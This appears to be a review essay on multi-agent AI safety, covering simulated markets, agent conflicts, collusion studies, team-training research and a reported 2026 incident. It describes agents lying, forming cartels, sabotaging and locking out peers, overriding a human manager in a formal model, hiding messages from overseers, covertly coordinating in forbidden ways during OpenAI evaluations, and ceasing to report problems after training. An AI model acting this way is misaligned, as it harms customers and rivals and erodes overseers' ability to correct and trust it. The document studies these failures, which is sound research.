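A remedy for one failure can worsen another. A private channel lets two drivers agree on which side of the road to use and two rivals settle a dispute, but it also lets two shops fix their prices. Training can have similar side effects. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude behaved in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending businesses, after Anthropic had trained it in business and in resisting hostile agents. Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left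 this training out for Opus 4.8.

### One program, three languages

Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. The agents worked on separate machines and could all change the program on a fourth. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another's accounts and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

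- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- No settlement: the agents are still fighting when time runs out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and only two or three runs ended in any of the other three ways. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours.

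The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it reflects only how the runs ended. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't always more cooperative, and that they can use force more quickly. If the program had been serving customers, even a temporary lockout could have done damage.

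In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions clashed and asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for metrics that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The two losing agents accepted the result and gave up their users' goals, although no user had set the contest's rules.

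The three agents were copies of one model, so a proposal that seemed fair to one probably seemed fair to the others. Agents from different developers might find it harder to agree. The three agents also had administrative rights on the shared machine, and much of the sabotage would have been impossible without those rights.

### Sellers that stop competing

In a Bertrand game, sellers compete by choosing prices. Suppose five sellers each pay $10 per item, and 100 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all five charge $15, each sells 20 items and earns $100 per round. A seller that drops its price to $14.90 sells all 100 and earns $490. But if the others then cut their prices to $10 permanently, it earns nothing from then on, whereas staying at $15 would have earned it $500 over five rounds.

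Let δ be how much a seller values a dollar of profit in the next round compared with a dollar now. Keeping the high price gives it 1/n of the total profit in every round, where n is the number of sellers. Undercutting gives it nearly all of the profit once. Keeping the high price pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

That is 0.5 with two sellers, 0.8 with five and 0.875 with eight, so high prices should be harder to sustain with more sellers.

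Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents that had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but fierce competition between sellers with equal costs would also lead to equal prices. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far prices stayed above cost, and Anthropic gives no figures for that.

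In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured prices. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 models and couldn't send messages. Most had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and these agents are labelled "patient" in the table.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
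| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that wants profit now | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler program that learns by trial and error | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Collusion without messages was fragile when there were many sellers or when they differed in patience, data or type of program. A difference in model size didn't prevent it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Anthropic's results look more worrying for markets with many sellers, but it used different models and a different version of the game. Keppo and colleagues also found that sellers took longer to agree when there were more of them, so five sellers might have raised prices in a longer experiment.

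*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) points out that silent collusion is difficult because sellers have to settle on one of many prices above the competitive one without discussing it. This may be easier for copies of a model because they tend to make the same choice. The paper argues that agents should have to pass a certification before they make market decisions. But *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that prices depend on how sellers deploy their agents and how their rivals set prices, as well as on the model and prompt. An agent could therefore pass a test against one set of rivals and collude with another.

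Price-fixing resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates. When Anthropic had agents play it repeatedly and let them communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Some decision theorists argue that copies should cooperate in this game because each can expect the others to choose as it does, but these agents defected even though they chose alike.

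In the pricing game, agents cooperated at the customers' expense, but in the prisoner's dilemma they failed to cooperate when it would have harmed nobody. Making agents more cooperative in general might fix the failure in the prisoner's dilemma but make the pricing game worse for customers.

### A town and a marketplace

Markets can also fail without collusion if agents don't respond to prices or compare offers. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses, where they could set prices and pay wages. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

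When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 50% more businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. Total wages rose only 3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. About 7,000 of the roughly 1.05 million rupees in extra revenue went to wages. Owners changed the prices of only 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, about the same share as when there were few tourists.

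Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still held 96.7% of the money, while people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

The agents don't seem to have bargained hard. They called the tool for changing prices about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls. Prices stayed stable partly because the design gave every business a ready-made price list. Reminding owners that they could raise wages might have changed the result, but Regmi and colleagues didn't test this. Switching to another model changed every economic outcome they compared, and median wealth fell by 23%, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

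Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested whether agents could find good deals for customers. In the larger version of this Microsoft simulation, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with parking. The benefit of a purchase was

benefit = value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. A meal worth $40 to the customer gives a benefit of $22 if it costs $18. If the restaurant has no parking, the customer simply loses $18.

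When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With an ordinary text search, most of the stronger models still did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. But the models made worse choices when the search returned 100 results instead of 3, which lowered the total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

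The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time depending on the model. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. The customer loses nothing if the offers are equally good, but otherwise businesses have more reason to reply quickly than to offer better food or lower prices.

Some businesses tried to cheat with invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models often sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used hidden instructions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may resist better and compare more offers.

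### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

Suppose one agent can read a company's salaries but can't send email outside, and another can send email but can't read the salaries. Neither can leak the salaries alone, but together they can. In cases like this, researchers say that safety doesn't compose, meaning that a group can be unsafe even when each member is safe.

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that this is true of many safety properties. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct an agent or switch it off. It may also have dangerous abilities that no member has. His clearest example is the hacking group GTG-1002, which got Claude to help with espionage by splitting the work into parts that looked harmless and giving them to separate agents. He also cites research in which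 organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone, and the July 2026 incident, in which some of OpenAI's agents justified an attack by pointing out that others were taking part.

These examples vary in strength. The GTG-1002 hackers set out to hide the harmful purpose, and they could have given the parts to a single agent in separate sessions. The case shows that monitoring each part alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that good agents become bad in groups. Anderson concedes that the agents in the July incident had probably begun looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. He also cites a study that found it is currently easy to prevent misaligned ideas from spreading between agents, though he suspects that such spread is hard to simulate realistically.

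Some safety properties of individual agents also hold for the group. If no agent in a group can send email outside the company, the group can't either. Anderson claims only that safety often fails to carry over in this way.

The formal result he cites is by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. It starts with one agent that can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much the action is worth to people. If it waits, the person can block a harmful action, but may also make a mistake. The agent's belief about the value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent prefers to wait if

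|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

It therefore defers when it is uncertain and the person's judgement is good. When σ and β are both 1, it defers for any μ between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can approve or stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48. If both run, they share a budget, so the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. If the other agent has switched itself off, each agent prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. The table shows what agents 1 and 2 expect when neither has switched itself off:

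| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.41 and 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.40 |

In both columns, agent 1 does better by launching. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 gets 0.10 by launching and 0.03 by waiting, so it launches too. Both agents override the manager, although each expected a better result if both waited. They launch because an agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

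The problem disappears if the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. Each agent's choice then adds the same amount whatever the other does, so agents that would wait when acting alone also wait when acting together. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but find that it does not hold in general when the actions affect each other.

The same formula shows that the problem can arise even when the advertising agents prefer waiting by more than 0.01. With this budget split, both launching is an equilibrium whenever each agent expects its own campaign to gain more than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount. An agent alone would wait at any expected gain up to 0.5.

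A better objection is that the model's agents choose at the same moment and can't communicate. They also calculate their best responses exactly, which language models may not do. Communication could help when waiting is also an equilibrium. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence agents that get 6 points each if both wait for human approval and 3 each if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each would do best to wait if it knew the other would, but the paper still classes the pair as incorrigible because both acting is also an equilibrium.

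The model also assumes that an agent can override the person. If the advertising software requires the manager's approval for every launch, the agents' preferences don't matter unless they find a way around the software.

### Rules, mediators, markets and people

Anthropic points out that courts, markets, peer review and the wish to protect a reputation help people deal with conflicting interests, alongside good judgement. Agents mostly lack equivalents of these institutions and incentives. Researchers have proposed several kinds of institution for agents, each suited to different disputes.

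Shared rules take little effort to set up, and they work well when nobody gains by breaking them. For example, two drivers only need to agree on which side to pull over. In the migration conflict, a lock on the program would have prevented most of the fighting, as long as the agents couldn't remove it.

Rules against collusion are harder to enforce. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to instructions to avoid colluding, but a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to give one. A regulator could ban private channels or read the messages, but agents can hide messages in ordinary text. In a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Agents can also collude without messages, as in the pricing games that had no channel. Restricting access to rivals' price data might help, but customers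 need some of the same data to compare offers.

A mediator, a neutral party that hears each side and proposes a settlement, could have discovered within minutes that the three migration agents had different instructions. But a mediator that collects rival sellers' plans and recommends a price to each of them could run a cartel. The US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage over information-sharing that can help competitors coordinate. Mediators are therefore safer in disputes where a settlement would not harm outsiders.

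Markets suit disputes over things that can be bought or shared out, such as computing time. They need agents that compare offers and adjust prices, and the agents in the two simulations did this poorly. Variety among agents also helps, since Keppo and colleagues' sellers found it harder to keep prices high when they differed in patience or used different kinds of program. A market is less useful for deciding which programming language to use, because an auction would favour the richest user over the best plan.

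A person with authority over all the agents involved has to decide that kind of dispute. In the migration conflict, that would be whoever owns the program. If the agents belong to different companies, the companies would need a contract that names an arbitrator in advance. Bansal and colleagues also favour keeping people involved in high-stakes purchases.

People decide slowly, though, so an agent that waits for them may lose out to one that doesn't. The software should freeze whatever is in dispute for every agent until the person decides. People also can't handle thousands of small disputes a day, so they need to set rules for the common ones and personally decide those where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

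## Can agents learn to organise themselves?

People who design auctions, locks, mediators or prompts that appoint a chief executive decide in advance how agents should work together. Agents might instead learn this through training, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted. Its main example was Anthropic's Research feature, whose prompts specified the subagents' roles and how many the lead agent should launch. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to their requests until developers trained models to reason without it. With enough computing power and trial and error, models could also learn how many subagents a task needs, how to divide the work and what to do when subagents interfere with each other.

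The prediction had limits. Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, which many customers won't want to pay for, and the largest gains come from tasks that can be split into parts that share little context. The prediction also covered only the next year or two, and mainly agents from one provider or user. Within those limits, it has held up fairly well. OpenAI now trains its frontier models to launch subagents and delegate work to them, and in November 2026 two research groups described ways to train whole teams of agents.

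### One reward for the whole team

In s³, Jha and colleagues train a team of identical agents that have no roles and no turn order, and that send and read messages only if they choose to. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Every agent in a team gets the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × tokens used / tokens allowed)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half of its token allowance gets a reward of 0.875, one that succeeds with all of it gets 0.75, and one that fails gets 0. The penalty for using tokens discourages needless messages. It applies only to teams that succeed, because otherwise a failing team could improve its reward by giving up early.

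The reward depends on the team's best result so that an agent that passes on a vital fact and never answers gets as much as the teammate that submits the answer. Averaging the agents' results would reward each agent for being right itself, so agents might solve the problem separately and argue until they agreed. Summing them would give larger teams a higher reward just for their size.

To tell good teamwork from bad, s³ has eight separate teams attempt each problem and compares their rewards. The team-relative advantage of team g is

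A = (R_g − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of the eight teams score 0.9 and the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.225 and the standard deviation 0.39, so the successful teams get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training raises the probability of everything the successful agents wrote, including their messages and private reasoning, and lowers the probability of everything the failed agents wrote. This also reinforces pointless messages in successful teams, but failed teams send them too, so the effects tend to cancel out. As teams grow, each agent has less influence on the result and the signal gets noisier.

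If all eight teams fail, the agents learn nothing from the comparison. In the first of the two tasks below, teams initially succeeded about 3% of the time, so all eight would fail in 78% of groups.

### Pooling numbers and searching a maze

In the first task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and some agent must submit everyone's numbers in ascending order. In the second, agents search separate copies of a maze with 391 rooms and 27 places where the exit could be. The first agent to find the exit wins for the team. A complete search takes up to 780 moves, usually more than one agent can afford. Here are the success rates with four agents, the team size used in training:

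| Training | Pooling numbers | Finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 93% | 90% |
| Each agent earns a reward only for its own success | 13% | 91% |
| Imitating the model's own successful teams | 35% | Not tested |
| Team reward but no messages | Not tested | 70% |
| Best of four agents trained alone | Not tested | 80% |

The teams that pooled numbers learned a routine in which each agent announced its number to everyone once and then read the others' messages. At first, about half of the teams had an agent that never sent its number. Early in training, the few teams that already used the routine succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed through direct messages, so the shared reward favoured it. By the end of training, about 80% of teams used it.

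The routine also worked in teams somewhat larger than those in training. With eight agents, s³ succeeded about 55% of the time and imitation about 2%. With twelve, its lead fell to 18 points, and with sixteen every method struggled, as expected when one lost number spoils the answer. Early in training, teams usually failed because an agent hadn't shared a number. Late in training, 71% of the failed teams had an agent that received every number but wrote one down wrongly.

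Agents rewarded individually learned not to send messages. Sending its own number helps an agent's teammates answer but doesn't help the agent itself. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, although a silent agent made its team about 6 percentage points less likely to succeed. All the agents would have done better if everyone had shared, but each did better by waiting for the others, and when all of them waited, none had the full list.

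This free-riding doesn't seem to have been deliberate. The agents mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their reasoning turns, and the silent ones often planned to send their number. Many of them were notified of a teammate's message before they had sent anything, turned to their inbox and never went back to the plan. Individual rewards didn't correct that habit. The maze had no such conflict, since a teammate's report could help an agent reach the exit itself, and individual rewards worked as well there as shared ones.

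Messages helped in the maze because all agents saw the doors of a room in the same order and tended to try the first one. Without messages, teams often failed when the exit lay behind the third door of the first junction. With messages, agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished, which cut the overlap between their searches nearly in half. But in 32% of failed s³ teams, an agent had read a false report that the branch with the exit was empty.

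### How much of this did the agents work out themselves?

The maze results are weaker evidence of self-organisation than they seem. Before the reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues trained the model on scripted demonstrations in which four explorers claimed branches and reported dead ends. The agents kept the script's two message templates throughout. After the demonstrations alone, teams found the exit 85% of the time, and reinforcement learning added about 5 percentage points. Teams trained by reinforcement learning without the demonstrations found it only 14% of the time, no better than four agents trained alone.

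Number pooling is better evidence, because those agents started from a model that had not been trained on demonstrations. But their prompt told them to share their numbers and included a sample announcement to all teammates. The sample used the number forty-two, and when agents later misstated their own number, they gave forty-two in a quarter of cases. The agents learned to follow a routine the prompt had suggested, reliably and at the right time.

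The comparison with best-of-N is also close. In the maze, s³ was 9 points ahead with four agents and 7 points ahead with six, but only the lead with six remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With eight or more agents, best-of-N did about as well because its independent searches nearly always found the exit. The researchers tested only two tasks, used very small models and trained each condition once. They repeated the tests six times, but that doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced the same routine.

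### A company with a built-in chief executive

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, and more structure. One agent, the chief executive, can hire up to eight specialists, write their job descriptions, choose their tools and fire them. All the agents are copies of the same model and share a message board, and training rewards them for the total the organisation earns before a deadline. The deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five, makes parallel work worthwhile. Hiring fewer agents than the budget allows brings a penalty, so the chief executive can't freely discover that a task needs only one agent.

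Within this frame, the organisations changed over 200 training steps:

| | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead engineers, as a share of hires on software projects | 1% | 11% |
| Organisations in which agents reviewed one another's work | 40% | 67% |
| Software plans that gave each agent its own component | 71% | 36% |
| Software plans with one main builder, plus testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |

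Unlike typical middle managers, the lead engineers spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, and did about twice as much of the building. The others sent their work to the lead and read its log to check the project's progress. This arrangement avoids some of the trouble coding agents have fitting separately written parts together. Communication took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Organisations that communicated very little or a great deal earned less than average.

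The main benefit was speed. On a set of olympiad-level proofs, a single agent scored 23.8% and an organisation with eight specialists scored 39.0%, but a single agent made to use as many tokens as the organisation scored 38.8%. That agent needed an estimated 132 minutes per problem and the organisation 48, assuming fixed token speeds. When eight agents worked independently and the model then picked one answer, the score was 34.8%. Over 14 benchmarks, the organisation scored less than a point higher than these independent agents but took only a little over half as long. On a set of command-line tasks, hiring eight specialists lowered the score from 48.3% to 41.6%.

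Training seems to affect how well a model uses such a structure. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while their own model did better in the organisation than alone on 12. But the other models may just have been unfamiliar with the tools. Agents in Avalon-M1 can also read one another's complete logs, so Jha and colleagues suggest that some of the gain could come from one agent in effect seeing everything, with little need for the others to decide what to share.

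### Teamwork without training for it

Models can also cooperate well without extra training if the task provides feedback on their performance. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared folder with a log, a list of failed ideas and a scoreboard. No agent had a role, but each claimed a numbered slot and announced an approach that nobody else had taken. The prompt instructed agents to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one variation of their own.

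The agents played 25 puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. Teams of three completed 4.6% of games, the same share as 13 independent agents would, and teams of five completed 8.0%, the same share as 33 would. In one game that a single agent never completed in 64 attempts, teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. But teams of five completed only four of the 25 games, and two of those accounted for more than four-fifths of their successes. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had coordinated badly in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

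Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. A task has m stages, and X_ij is the time agent i needs for stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has gone through every stage, while a team can move on as soon as any member completes the current one:

T(independent) = min over agents of (X_i1 + … + X_im)

T(team) = (fastest time for stage 1) + … + (fastest time for stage m)

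Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, and another agent needs the reverse. Alone, each takes six hours. If they share the first result, they finish in two. The model assumes that agents can share results without overhead and that they then continue searching in different ways. If five agents all copy the leader's result and then try the same next step, they are no faster than one.

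The agents also have to recognise when a stage is complete. The puzzle games show when a player has cleared a level, but Terminal-Bench runs its official test only after the agents have finished. Pairs of agents succeeded 60.7% of the time on Terminal-Bench, slightly less than the 62.4% for two independent attempts. That trial was small, and it favoured the independent attempts because the official test was used to pick the better of the two.

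Teams also need enough computing power to get past the initial overhead of coordinating. Independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. When five agents shared one agent's budget on two of the games, they did worse than a single agent. With larger budgets, a team's advantage could last for days. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits and got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human version and 3,160 for the best of four independent agents. Near the end, one agent's version was behind the current best, so the agent combined its design for the middle of the network with a teammate's design for the last layer, and the result took the lead.

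### An organisation nobody planned

In s³, Avalon-M1 and the puzzle games, researchers wanted the agents to cooperate and gave them the means to do so. In July 2026, agents organised themselves during OpenAI cybersecurity evaluations in which each was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and the group they formed pursued goals that were outside their tasks and that OpenAI had forbidden.

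*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a collaboration that began when one agent asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and the paper counts more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, while most later messages shared information and ideas. Some agents that happened to have the same task formed their own teams.

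About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that became a coordinator without being appointed. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and it sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those sent in the group while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that led back to the coordinator, which suggests a share between 17% and 48% for the whole group. The coordinator also made some agents recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks.

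The agents developed shared words, including HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP, to avoid disturbing one another's work. These worked partly like locks, but only while other agents chose to respect them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that decided to wait because another had called a hold, and a different agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. The agents also duplicated work, which the coordinator described as "too many duplicate efforts".

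Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But the agents shared a false belief about how OpenAI would grade them, and according to OpenAI, none of their work improved their scores. The group may also have depended on a few members. Its activity fell sharply once all the main coordinators that the investigators identified had finished their runs, although many other runs ended at the same time and the agents had found little of use by then.

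### Did training for teamwork cause it?

OpenAI thinks its training contributed. It trains models to exchange information with subagents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes some of them generalised from this to cooperating without the tool. When it reviewed the training records, it found rare cases in which one agent left a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid, and another found it and concluded that the two could work together. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs that led to the model behind most of the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases became more common.

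According to Anderson, OpenAI also thinks that training agents to serve as subagents under an orchestrator taught them to defer to other agents. That would help explain why so many set their own tasks aside for the group's. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The evidence for this explanation comes from reading records afterwards. A direct test would train the same model with and without the teamwork and compare how often each version looks for partners, but OpenAI has published no such test. Other causes are also likely, because an agent that can't solve its task and never gives up has a reason to look for help, whatever its training. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed with each other.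 Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in.

Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, in a less serious incident, and says it would help to know whether Anthropic trains subagents in a similar way. He would be less worried if such training explained most of the behaviour. If agents instead learn to seek out allies from any training that rewards results, removing the teamwork exercises wouldn't stop them from doing so.

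### What else agents learn from working in teams

Avalon-M1 shows that training for teamwork can change how agents treat people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues tested the model in three invented scenarios at different points in its training. The agents almost always refused to do harm. None took control from the human committee or joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign a false safety report. But they became less likely to tell anyone:

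| Scenario | What the figures count | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from a human committee | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | At most 7% |
| A company wants its engineers to sign a false safety report | Engineers who inform the regulator | 68% | 53% |
| Other agents urge the group to join a cyberattack | Runs with a report to the evaluation's staff | 77% | 0% |

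The fall in the second row could be due to chance, and reporting there had dropped much lower before it recovered. The other two declines were large and lasting. In most runs the agents still considered reporting in their private reasoning. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it. The researchers didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the decline could come from long reinforcement learning in general and have little to do with teams.

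The training also didn't make agents more trusting. In one game, each of eight agents could take a guaranteed payment or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share that tried to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%, and the agents increasingly justified the safe choice by saying they couldn't rely on the others. In a game about contributing to a common fund, they gave 94–97% of their money throughout training when they could punish those who held back. Without punishment, contributions rose to 81%, dropped to 31% and ended at about half. But inside their own organisations, agents planned or offered help to teammates far more often as training went on. They seem to have learned to cooperate when it benefited them, which is what the training rewarded.

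Other ways of training teams have their own side effects. Anderson warns that if developers reward agents according to how much each appears to contribute, agents may free-ride, exaggerate their part or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. The silent agents in the number task show that free-riding can appear even in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. He also expects that pressure to save tokens could make messages harder for people to read. In s³, that pressure shortened messages to about 41 characters, but they remained plain English sentences such as "My private number is forty-two." Sending one number gives agents little reason to invent a code, so this result is weak evidence about agents that work together for days.

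Adding a model that watches for bad behaviour may not solve these problems. Anderson argues that if the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents will learn to do it less visibly. Zarov and colleagues plan instead to reward agents for reporting problems to people. That would test their explanation for the decline, but they would also have to check that the reported problems are real.
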